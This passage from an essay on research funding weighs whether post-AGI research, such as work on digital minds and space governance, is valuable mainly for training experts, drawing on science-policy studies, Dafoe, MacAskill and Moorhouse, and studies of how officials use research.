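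This answers the complaint about numbers better than the complaint about time. Many biomedical graduates spend years in temporary postdoctoral posts while they wait for an academic job. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites a study finding that biomedical researchers who took such a post earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it. The post helped people get a permanent academic job, but their chances fell considerably as time went on. Someone who leaves for industry after six years as a postdoc may bring the company little more than someone who left after one, and the company has lost five years of that person's work.

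More research money can lengthen the wait for a permanent job. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* compared postdoctoral researchers before and after Congress doubled the NIH's budget around the turn of the century. The average time they had spent in their latest post rose by about four months in biomedical fields and fell by about two months in other fields. Biomedical researchers kept up their rate of publication while the rate elsewhere declined, so the extra money was not wasted, but some of it seems to have paid people to stay in temporary jobs for longer.

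Not everyone who leaves a university takes the benefit somewhere useful. Tham and colleagues found no offsetting move into American industry or government after a funding gap, and people who kept working in the United States earned about 20 per cent less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Babina and colleagues found that funding cuts made people more likely to join new businesses in general but less likely to join high-tech ones. The reply to the critics is more convincing for graduates who choose to leave for a job that needs their skills than for people who leave because a grant ran out.

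### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025 the US government has terminated research grants, awarded fewer new ones and proposed much deeper cuts. *Impact of NIH Grant Terminations* (2025), by the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, reports that the NIH had terminated 2,282 grants by 4 June 2025, including grants for training and career development. The NIH later restored some terminated grants. Knott's *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (2026) reports that the agency still made nearly 12 per cent fewer awards in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before President Trump returned to office.

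Some cuts fell directly on training. ASBMB, a society of American biochemists that lobbies for science funding, said in spring 2025 that the NSF had halved its graduate fellowships and that the NIH had removed 55 per cent of its research training programmes, including half of those for graduate students. These figures date from a time when policy was changing quickly. *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that the number of early-career researchers with NIH funding in 2025 was the lowest for any comparable period since 2016.

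Official figures in NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) show that 9.9 per cent fewer people began full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in 2025 than in 2024. Total doctoral enrolment still rose by 0.9 per cent, because most doctoral students had started in earlier years. This may also explain why Wosen's *Enrollment in biomedical degree programs rose last fall despite funding turmoil* reports more mixed results from another set of figures.

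The next year's intake looks smaller still. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 large research universities admitted 15 per cent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025. Miller and Smith work for the universities' association, which campaigns against the cuts, but the universities supplied the admissions data.

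Funding is not the only possible cause. Applications from abroad fell by 21 per cent for 2026, probably in part because of immigration policy. According to Zhou (2026), in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*, a Chinese news article about the official figures, the number of new doctoral students fell in 2025 by 16.2 per cent among those on temporary visas and by 4.4 per cent among US citizens and permanent residents. The 4.4 per cent fall is a better guide to the effect of funding, though the job market may also have contributed. For 2026, applications from Americans rose by 3 per cent while universities cut the places available to them, so a lack of interest cannot explain the fall in their admissions.

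Universities reduced admissions before Congress had agreed to most of the proposed cuts. Zhou notes that the NSF's budget fell by only 0.9 per cent in the 2026 fiscal year, although the administration then asked for a cut of about 55 per cent for 2027. A university that admits a doctoral student commits itself for five or six years, and some universities now let departments admit only students whose funding is already secure. According to Miller and Smith, students who lost their grants have also had to change topic or supervisor, which can delay their degrees by more than a year. Many now depend on emergency university money that would otherwise have supported new students.

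A government that wanted to protect training while cutting research would therefore have to preserve the fellowship budget, guarantee each student several years of support, and keep enough laboratories running for students to work in. Most students who would have begun a doctorate in 2025 would have finished around 2030 or 2031, so the smaller intake has not yet affected employers.

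## Why do some people value post-AGI research mainly for the experts it creates?

The studies of basic research covered work that governments had already paid for. Some people who study AI have extended the same kind of argument to decisions that nobody has yet had to make. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, applied it to the study of how people and institutions can best handle the arrival of advanced AI. That subject is broader than post-AGI research but includes some of the same problems, such as how to share the wealth that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might produce.

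### Research as preparation for decisions

In Dafoe's model, researchers produce assets that other people later use to make important decisions well. Those people may be heads of state, generals, diplomats, company executives or AI researchers. An asset can be a technical solution or a strategic insight, but it can also be a competent adviser, or the credibility and connections that get an adviser heard.

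Funders can disagree about which benefits of research matter most. In what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. He thinks this model suits applied research with a well-defined goal, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. He also says researchers help keep it popular, because funders reward a concrete account of what a project will deliver and careers depend heavily on publications. In the field-building model, research is valuable mainly for the expertise, credibility, networks and careers it creates.

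Dafoe favours the field-building model for AI governance. He estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of this research comes from assets other than the written product. He thinks the written product matters more in AI safety research, but still accounts for less than half of the value.

These are personal estimates with no calculation behind them, and the 80 per cent covers much more than human capital. Dafoe's other assets are:

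- bringing people with different expertise to AI governance;
- making researchers more competent;
- giving authority and prestige to people with thoughtful views;
- widening the field's network and its capacity to take on junior people;
- screening, training, credentialing and placing those junior people.

Prestige and connections can greatly help a government adviser, but they are not know-how, and an adviser who has both can still be wrong. Screening, which means identifying people who are already able, is also different from training, and economists try to exclude its effect when they estimate what a doctorate adds. But a minister who needs advice quickly benefits if a field has already identified the able people.

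Dafoe compares this with government funding of basic research. Governments award grants and fellowships mainly on the merits of the proposed research, but they typically justify the spending by its by-products, such as national expertise, talent networks, new businesses and absorptive capacity. For the same reason, he advises aiming for good research even when the main goal is to build a field. A researcher is unlikely to gain much competence or credibility from a careless paper.

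The estimate also depends on the state of the field. Dafoe was estimating the value of supporting research in 2020, when AI governance was new and had few researchers. He expects the product model to fit better as a problem becomes clearer, more urgent and in need of a written solution. His extreme case is drafting the constitution of an important new institution, though he thinks the drafters' tacit knowledge would matter even then.

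### The example of nuclear weapons

Dafoe writes most about how countries might jointly control dangerous AI research, especially for military use. He predicts that any plan written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, because too much depends on which governments are strong, what the risks turn out to be and which parts of AI development anyone can control. Trying to write one can still be useful. Dafoe says he has learned a great deal about the problem from research, reading and conversation, and that he finds these lessons hard to write down but could use them in a particular situation. He is claiming tacit knowledge, like that of Collins's laser builders.

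He draws an analogy with nuclear weapons. In 1913, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and their effects on world politics, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that countries would need some form of global control. When governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on many things Wells could not have known, including US-Soviet bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making bombs, the rules of the new United Nations and the personalities involved.

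The most serious American plan for international control of atomic energy, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, then distorted the plan and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that governments need experts on many subjects who can adapt their knowledge to a specific negotiation and whom powerful people trust.

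The example supports the importance of experts, but it is weaker evidence for funding speculative research to train them. Bush and Oppenheimer learned about atomic weapons by helping to develop them. Wells, who speculated about them decades earlier, contributed a piece of writing. The experts also failed to secure international control. Access to power did not guarantee good advice either, since Groves used his monopoly on information about nuclear supplies to spread the mistaken belief that the United States would long remain the only nuclear power. A government with several independent experts would have been better able to correct him.

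### What can wait for later AI?

Experts are useful only if they will still have work to do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people need to prepare for, given that later AI might solve them. They think AI that could replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The argument begins with the case for deferral, which means leaving a problem for later, more capable AI. If a superintelligence is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals people did not intend, it will take control and other preparations will not matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems, so only alignment is worth working on now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, a chemist searching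 for new drugs by hand today can help only until that AI arrives.

But they give several reasons why deferral can fail:

- *The problem arrives first.* Someone might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country before superintelligence exists. Other people could not then ask the superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the person who seized the country would control it.
- *An opportunity closes.* Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could last.
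- *Some preparations take years.* Governments need time to negotiate treaties and build institutions, however good their AI advice is.
- *Some bargains require uncertainty.* The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.
- *People may not use the advice.* Officials may lack access to the best AI, distrust it or listen only when they like the answer.

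Preparing for AGI includes training people, which takes years. If people remain in control, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know and believe, and they may not be able to learn quickly enough once technology accelerates. If technology started to advance at ten times its usual speed on the day a student began a five-year doctorate, the student would graduate after fifty years' worth of technological change. A funder who leaves a question to later AI may still get the answer in time, but cannot make up for years of delayed training. AI tutors might shorten the training, but students would still have to read, think and argue at human speed.

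MacAskill and Moorhouse want some people to develop expertise even in subjects they would otherwise leave until later, such as nanotechnology and technology for changing people's preferences. Both will probably come late, so preparing now has limited value, but they could affect other problems before then. More generally, MacAskill and Moorhouse want at least some people to have deep knowledge of each major challenge, so that they could find out sooner how much it matters and whether anyone can do anything useful about it.

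This claim is more modest than Dafoe's. "At least some people" could mean half a dozen for each subject, and most of the paper's recommendations concern laws, institutions and AI tools. On digital minds, the paper describes the most important work now as research into which rights would be desirable, and under what conditions, so it calls mainly for answers rather than experts.

### The argument step by step

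Neither work contains the whole inference from basic research to post-AGI research. Combined with the science-policy literature, they suggest an argument like this:

1. After AGI, people will still make important decisions about problems such as digital minds and space, some of them at short notice.
2. Answers that researchers write today will mostly be too early or too general to settle those decisions.
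3. Doing research gives people know-how that they cannot fully write down and can apply to new problems.
4. People need years to acquire this know-how, so they cannot wait until the decisions arrive.
5. When the decisions arrive, the people trained will be available, decision-makers will listen to them, and they will contribute something that AI cannot.

*Conclusion:* the main reason to fund post-AGI research now is the experts it creates.

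Only premise 3, about know-how, rests mainly on science-policy evidence, such as Zellner's survey and Waldinger's study of doctoral students. But those studies covered scientists and mathematicians, and policy research may teach people differently. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a researcher at MacAskill and Moorhouse's organisation calls its work "weird, speculative, philosophy-flavored" and says they sometimes miss the quicker feedback of empirical research.

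Premise 4 rests partly on fact, since a doctorate takes years, and partly on a forecast of how much time is left. The other three premises are judgements about the future. Premise 5 combines three such judgements, so a funder can be fairly confident of each but doubt the premise as a whole. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is 34 per cent.

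The premises also do not show that post-AGI research is a better use of money than the alternatives. If a programme costs £1 million and produces £100,000 of benefit through experts and £20,000 through papers, experts are its main product, but it is not worth funding.

### What current programmes aim to produce

Several recent programmes nevertheless describe their purpose in terms close to the field-building model. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, invited applications for work on digital minds and called the small number of people in the field its "main bottleneck". Longview had already supported research and career-transition fellowships on the subject, which zdgroff (2025) announced on its behalf in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. Lucius Caviola, who leads a new centre for the subject, says in the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge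 Digital Minds* that the centre's members want to "build the field now". The centre helped organize a short course for 15 people, and the call for applicants, *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship (Aug 3–9, Cambridge University)*, said that the world needs people who are prepared.

Two other programmes cover broader subjects. *AIS Collab is piloting an AGI preparedness course* (2026) describes a fellowship on how to make the future good if humanity survives. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers research placements at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which says it works by "producing rigorous research and fostering talent".

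| Programme | Length | What participants do | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, research fellowship | 1–2 years | Research on digital minds, not tied to a specific project | Support promising researchers |
| Longview Philanthropy, career development fellowship | A few months to a year | Study, take internships or explore new roles | Help people move into the field |
| Digital Minds Fellowship, Cambridge | 1 week | Study philosophy, AI and strategy, then plan a project and a career | Prepare people to work on digital minds |
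| Better Futures Fellowship | 9 weeks, part-time | Hold discussions for five weeks, then complete a project in four | Enlarge a field of "a handful of researchers" |
| GovAI, winter fellowship | 3 months | Carry out a supervised research project | Start or speed up careers in AI governance |

Longview Philanthropy's research fellowships come closest to funding people rather than particular research results. Longview asked applicants for research plans only to help judge their interest in the subject and their promise as researchers. But it also preferred work that could have concrete effects fairly soon, and said it was less likely to fund theoretical philosophy of mind with no connection to practical questions. It planned separate grants for applied work, typically between $50,000 and $2 million.

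The organizers generally agree with Dafoe that people building a field should still try to produce something good. Everyone on the Better Futures Fellowship has to complete a public piece of research or field-building. Participants also choose a major challenge and apply a "punt test" to check whether they could leave it to later AI. GovAI's fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal, and may then write a report, a journal article or a blog post.

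These descriptions are evidence of the organizers' aims but not of their results. GovAI says its former fellows have gone to work for governments, leading AI companies and universities, but people selected for such a competitive programme might have got similar jobs without it. The short courses are also very different from a doctorate. If Cohen and Levinthal were right about the limits of brief exposure, a week in Cambridge can introduce people to the subject and to one another, but most of the training has to come afterwards.

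### Rules that people are writing now

Dafoe's exception for problems that demand a written solution may already apply to parts of post-AGI research, such as work on rules for space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major space agreements by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They suggest requiring a high degree of international consensus before anyone sends a mission beyond the Solar System. Negotiators need wording for such a rule before countries sign the treaty, and experts who finish training after that would be too late to help draft it.

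AI companies are also writing model specifications, which are documents that describe how their AI should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the difficult case of an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be before it refuses?

The answers companies choose now might last. According to *Our research*, a list of papers from MacAskill and Moorhouse's organisation, Forethought, James Tillman identifies four things that could carry today's rules over to much more capable AI: training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations. He also warns of "wet cement" moments, when companies set precedents without much notice. Another paper on the list, by Tom Davidson, describes cases in which desirable goals for an AI's behaviour conflict, some of which it treats as possible within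 ten years.

If these rules last, a well-argued document that a company adopts this year could matter more than an expert who will be ready in ten years. But companies can rewrite their specifications far more easily than governments can renegotiate a treaty, and Tillman recommends that companies make later changes even easier. The easier those changes become, the less important it is to get the first version right, and the more useful it is to have people who can improve the next one.

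Even urgent written work, such as a treaty or a specification, needs experts to draft it. But the urgency gives a funder more reason to pay people who already know the subject to write it than to recruit beginners.

### Leaving most of the questions to AI

*Which questions can't we punt?* argues for deferring much more. It recommends focusing on decisions people will face before the capacity for strategic research grows a hundredfold, which it guesses will take about five years, though possibly anywhere from 1.5 to 15. It suggests postponing questions about later stages, such as space governance and AI welfare, unless there is an active reason to answer them now. It still favours a little low-effort work on most of them, in case the judgement about what can wait is wrong.

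On AI welfare, for example, researchers would keep studying when AI systems might deserve moral consideration and which early decisions would be hard to reverse. They would mostly postpone working out exactly how companies should respond when an AI reports on its own state.

One reader replied with a calculation. Suppose working on a question now would be worth *V* if AI never helped with it, and only a hundredth as much if AI later did a hundred times as much work. If the chance of that AI work is *p*, then:

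Expected value of working now = (1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *V* ÷ 100

With a 50 per cent chance, work done now keeps about half its value, and with a 90 per cent chance, about 11 per cent. Some topics are more than twice as valuable to work on as others, so a 50 per cent chance would often not change which topic is best.

The reader also considered how to divide researchers among topics. If the benefit of adding one researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working on a topic, the best number is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of massive AI help. A funder who wants 100 people on a problem that cannot wait should then put about 50 on an equally important one with a 50 per cent chance of such help, and about 10 on one with a 90 per cent chance, which is still more than a token effort.

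The disagreement is mainly about how high *p* should be. The reader thought it would rarely exceed 90 per cent, because outsiders may not have access to the best AI, ideas need time to spread, and AI may become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy. One of the essay's supporters answered that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted there would be much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

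Another reader pointed out that the essay concerns strategy, which consists almost entirely of thinking, while some other preparations, such as training people, have delays that AI cannot easily remove. A funder can therefore postpone a question without postponing the training of someone who might later work on it. That person still needs a research topic, but it could be a more immediate one, such as how courts or parliaments should adapt to the AI of the next few years. Much of the training would carry over to later problems if the skills are general, but less would if they are specific to digital minds or space.

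### A pause, or more work on alignment

Others doubt that post-AGI research is the right thing to fund. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) argues that if transformative AI arrives within ten years, researchers will not have solved these problems by then. Some similar philosophical problems have seen little progress in 300 years, and getting even one post-alignment problem wrong could be catastrophic. He considers research into which approach would help most, using human-level AI to solve the problems, and steering a superintelligence towards solving them. He would prefer to pause development of the most advanced AI, although he doubts that a pause is achievable.

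Dickens is pessimistic about written answers, which fits the second premise of the argument for training. But he judges research by whether it solves the problems, not by whether it prepares people to make better decisions about them. Someone could agree with him about how hard the problems are and still want a few people who understand the options. One critic, calebp, replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any of these problems that people could. calebp also thought the community already had many researchers and too few people doing other things, which is a reason not to train more. Another reader supported a pause but did not know how to help bring one about, whereas research on inequality at least suggested some useful actions.

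The case for putting the money into alignment is that if a misaligned AI takes control, nobody will be able to use expert advice on dividing up space. A funder who puts the chance of that at 90 per cent should expect such advice to be useful in at most one future in ten, while one who puts it at 10 per cent can expect it to be useful in up to nine in ten. The two funders' estimates of the value of post-AGI research can therefore differ ninefold even if they agree about everything else.

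Supporters reply that survival does not guarantee a good future and that very few people work on making that future better. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, to expand well beyond traditional AI safety into subjects such as AI welfare and the concentration of power. An additional researcher may well contribute more in a field of a dozen people than in a field of thousands, even if the larger field matters more overall.

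The training benefit gives funders little reason to choose post-AGI research over alignment research, because alignment research trains people too. Dafoe estimates that more than half the value of AI safety research also lies outside the written product. Training is a reason to prefer post-AGI research only if a funder expects that people will need experts on digital minds or space in particular, and that someone trained in alignment could not learn the subject in time.

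## Does evidence from laboratories and firms apply to speculative work meant to inform decisions?

The evidence that trained people carry the benefits of research comes mostly from chemists, engineers, physicists and mathematicians. They had four advantages. Employers already wanted to hire them, and they could discover many of their mistakes through their work while they were learning. There were thousands of them, so averages were meaningful, and economists could count their later patents, papers and salaries. People who study digital minds or the ownership of asteroids may lack all four advantages, however AI changes research.

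### Who would hire the experts?

A new PhD in chemistry can apply to many companies that run laboratories, but few employers seem to hire people for their knowledge of digital minds or space resources. Most of the jobs in these fields are probably at the university centres, think tanks and charities that also pay for the training. If those funders lost interest, both the training and the jobs would shrink.

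Besides a salary, an employer gives a trained person real problems, colleagues who understand the subject and a reason to keep learning. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that a recruit is most useful to an organisation whose staff already know something about the field. A ministry where nobody has thought about digital minds may not know whom to hire or what to ask them.

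Supporters of post-AGI research expect demand for experts to come later, when governments have to make decisions. This happened in 1945, when governments suddenly needed physicists to advise on atomic energy. But the experts have to stay available until then. If a funder trains 40 people and a tenth of those remaining leave the field each year, about 14 will be left after ten years. Some who left might return, but their knowledge would be out of date.

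A paper also goes out of date, but it costs almost nothing to keep. In the studies of companies, trained people had an advantage over discoveries because graduates could start work within months, while discoveries took years to become useful. Trained people lose much of that advantage when experts won't be needed for years.

### Can people become experts without feedback?

Experience does not always produce skill. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when it does. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed on two conditions:

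- *A regular environment.* There must be reliable signs of what is going on or what will happen next.
- *A chance to learn it.* People need long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. The researchers used these signs in a training programme for new nurses. Much of the nurses' tacit knowledge could be written down with effort.

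Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this more to the task than to the experts, because history depends on too many accidents for anyone to predict it far ahead.

Much post-AGI research looks more like political forecasting than nursing. The physicists Collins studied could tell whether they had learned to build a laser by whether it worked. Someone who proposes a rule for dividing up asteroids may wait decades to find out whether it works, and will never find out if governments choose a different rule.

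Reviewers and colleagues can provide feedback in the meantime, but it can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. In a small research field, the same few people may review the papers, award the grants and do the hiring, so a researcher who shares their mistakes may receive only encouragement.

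Confidence is also a poor guide to ability. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling sure. Dafoe may be right that his unwritten lessons about controlling AI would help in a crisis, but his sense that he has learned them is weak evidence that they would.

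This argument has an important limit, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitions, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A policy researcher usually has time to set out an argument step by step, and other people can check the steps. Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which they call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. Judging by the table, post-AGI researchers could likewise gain skill in some parts of their work.

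| Skill | What can correct mistakes during training | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Mathematical checks and comparison with past data | Whether the assumptions will hold after AGI |
| Law | Existing treaties, statutes and court rulings | How countries would treat a rule they have never needed |
| Philosophy | Objections that expose contradictions or hidden assumptions | Whether a consistent theory of moral status is true |
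| Forecasting | Questions with answers that arrive within months | Accuracy over decades |

People may trust an expert's judgement where it hasn't been tested, just because it has a good record elsewhere. Someone who forecasts next year's elections well may have no special insight into 2060. Kahneman and Klein think that professionals and the people who watch them both find it hard to see where real expertise ends.

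Formal methods solve only part of the problem. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with the results of statistical formulas or similar procedures. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65. But a formula needs many similar past cases, and there are none for the rights of digital minds. Researchers could more easily use Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member writes down why. This can reveal weaknesses in a draft treaty, though it cannot show which will matter.

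### From thousands of graduates to a few dozen

Arora and colleagues used more than 770,000 dissertations to estimate how companies respond to the supply of graduates. Probably only dozens or low hundreds of people work full-time on digital minds or space governance. An average from the larger group may be a poor guide to the smaller one, even if the two groups are equally talented.

Suppose one in every 100 people trained makes a contribution worth £10 million, and the other 99 make contributions worth £50,000 each. The average is about £150,000. A country that trains 5,000 people can expect around 50 of the large contributions, so its total will be fairly close to 5,000 times the average. A field that trains 30 people has a 74 per cent chance of producing no large contributions, in which case the return is only £50,000 per person. A funder who supported many small fields could rely on the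 average only if those fields resembled the ones used to calculate it.

A small field can also be worth more than the average suggests. A government with no expert on property in space might gain far more from its first one than a chemical company gains from its five-hundredth chemist. Arora and colleagues measured what happens when companies with thousands of suitable graduates get more of them, so their results don't measure the value of a first expert.

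The 26 émigré chemistry professors who went to the United States seem to have had a large effect on American invention. But they were already accomplished, and they arrived in a country with a chemical industry that could use what they knew. A minister choosing among only three specialists, all trained by the same organisation, is in a weaker position than a company choosing among hundreds of applicants.

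### Measuring better public decisions

A company that hires a poor chemist will probably notice eventually, because its products will fail or cost too much. Public decisions rarely provide such a clear test. A government negotiates a particular treaty once, and nobody can rerun the negotiation to see whether different advisers would have done better.

Salaries are also a worse measure of the benefit. Good advice on a space treaty could help billions of people who never pay the adviser, so the expertise may be valuable even if it brings low pay and no job offers. A funder then has to judge its value without the evidence that employers normally provide.

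Advice can also do harm. When an invention doesn't work, the loss is mostly the money spent on it, but a badly designed treaty could bind countries for decades. Kahneman and Klein warn that people tend to be too assertive when their judgements rest on flimsy, repetitive evidence, and that others then believe them more than they should. Training more experts may therefore not improve decisions, especially if those experts have had little chance to discover their mistakes.

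Research on the benefits of social science could help fill the gap, but Martin and Tang found few studies with evidence on what they call social knowledge. They are still confident that academic research has influenced health, social and education policy. Their examples from their own field include the idea of a "national system of innovation" and methods for assessing research. Decision-makers could read about these in print, so the examples do not show that the benefit depended on trained people.

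### How research reaches officials

Carol Weiss, a Harvard researcher, spent decades studying how governments use research. For *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980), she and her colleagues interviewed 155 senior people in American federal, state and local mental health organisations about whether and how they consciously used social science to make decisions.

Only 7 per cent described a specific use of research. One federal official said that data showing most alcoholics could be treated as outpatients had affected which services the agency emphasized. Another 50 per cent described general uses, such as keeping up with their field or deciding on a broad direction. Another 10 per cent said they used research but could not say how, and 22 per cent said they did not use it consciously, though many of them thought it had shaped their views. The other 11 per cent said they never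 used it.

Weiss concluded that ideas from research usually "creep" into policy. Officials combine them with what they learn from colleagues, conferences, television and their own experience, and later cannot say where an idea came from. Many of the officials also did not think of themselves as making decisions. They drafted plans, gave advice and revised other people's proposals, and a policy gradually took shape across many offices. There was often no single moment when someone could have applied a study's answer. In a 1977 article that Conaway quotes, Weiss wrote that research more often helps officials understand a problem than find its solution.

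This is evidence against the narrowest form of the product model, in which a researcher answers a specific question and a government adopts the answer. Few officials will look up a paper's formula for sharing asteroid-mining revenue. But Weiss's findings do not clearly support the field-building model either, because she did not compare the influence of experts with that of publications, and many of the ideas reached officials in writing. One psychiatrist mentioned an article in the journal *Science* about the consequences of giving patients a diagnostic label. Such an article can change how an official thinks about a problem even if it answers no particular question and the official never meets its author.

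In the same interviews, 79 per cent of officials also said they sometimes looked for studies, often because their agency was entering a new area or making an expensive decision. A government deciding for the first time whether digital minds could own property would be doing both. Its staff would need existing research on the question and someone who could tell them which parts of it to believe.

One disadvantage of knowledge creep for speculative research is that it is slow, even when the evidence is clear. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, notes from a class at which Weiss spoke, describes her work on DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Many of the districts Weiss studied cut back or dropped the programme, but only about eight years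 after the first evaluation. Some kept it because they valued the contact between children and the police.

The other disadvantage is that bad ideas can spread the same way as good ones. According to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of Weiss's 1979 article, sensational research can attract attention while important work goes unnoticed. Later studies may eventually correct a mistaken idea about drug education, but it will be harder to correct one about a society that does not yet exist.

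Legislatures depend more on personal contact than government agencies do. Weiss told the MIT class that gradual influence through ideas was much less common in the US Congress than in agencies. Members and staff read for only about ten minutes a day and relied heavily on conversation. One interviewee decided which research to pay attention to based on its author and publisher. This supports Dafoe's view that credibility and connections are valuable. But they are valuable to anyone who has them, and Weiss also reported that politicians most often used research to support positions they already held.

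### The mayors who heard about tax letters

Research can also have a direct effect. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities at a national convention. They invited 881 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Several earlier studies had found that such letters work. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder raised tax compliance by 10 per cent. An experienced local presenter explained the findings, answered questions and gave each mayor a printed summary.

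About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the economists telephoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether their municipality sent reminders. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

The economists compared all the invited municipalities with all the others, because mayors who chose to attend may have been unusually keen on raising taxes. They then attributed the difference to the mayors who attended. An effect of ten points among the 38 per cent of invited mayors who attended amounts to about four extra municipalities for every 100 invited. The ten-point estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly zero to 21 points.

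The experiment counts in favour of written results because a short talk and a printed summary of research findings influenced policy in another country, and nobody had to hire or train an expert. The researchers who had run the original studies were not there, and most of the mayors had probably never heard of them. Tax officials in the municipalities whose mayors attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information seems to have spread within local government.

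Someone still had to find the studies, judge their quality and explain them clearly, and the mayors trusted the organisation that ran the convention. But a few competent people with a good summary could inform hundreds of governments without placing an expert in each one.

Hjort and colleagues point out that they chose a cheap, simple and uncontroversial policy. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. The result fits Weiss's view that individual studies sometimes affect decisions directly, usually narrow ones. Deciding whether to send a letter is much narrower than deciding whether digital minds should have rights, and no one has run trials on the latter.

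In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, about programmes for young children. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn a study's results. After seeing the results, most changed their beliefs, but about a quarter did not. They gave more weight to larger studies, although probably less than a statistician would. A speculative paper has no sample size, so officials have less to judge it by and may rely on the author's reputation, deserved or not. Reputation would then have more influence over post-AGI policy than over tax letters.

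Good evidence is sometimes not enough to get even a simple policy adopted. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run to improve their communications with residents. The cities adopted only 27 per cent of the tested changes, and the strength of the evidence barely predicted which ones. They were much more likely to change a letter or message they already sent than to start sending a new one. Governments have few existing procedures for digital minds to which they could add a researcher's recommendation.

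A funder could also train the officials. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022) reports an experiment in Pakistan that randomly assigned deputy ministers to training in how to tell cause from coincidence. The training improved their exam results and made them value quantitative evidence more. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the officials received either an introductory book on the subject or a self-help book, and wrote assignments about it. This is some of the best evidence that training can change how policymakers treat research. But the trainees already worked in government, and they learned partly from a book.

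### The lesson of radio astronomy

Supporters of field-building can reasonably answer much of this by pointing to radio astronomy. It also looked useless to employers, and nobody planned it as training for industry, yet people who trained in it took their skills elsewhere. Zellner found that scientists who moved into German industry mainly used general problem-solving methods, not the latest theories. Someone who spends three years on digital minds may likewise learn to analyse hard problems and be useful in a ministry or a company, whatever happens to the original subject.

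The reply shows that research on a remote subject can produce useful people, but it is weaker on the quality of their training. A radio astronomer works with instruments and measurements, and can often discover that a promising signal came from faulty equipment. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists astronomers, physicists and mathematicians among the professions in which experience produces real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those with poor performance. Someone who advises on how rival countries will behave after AGI has a job more like the analyst's, even if the mathematics or law in the advice is sound.

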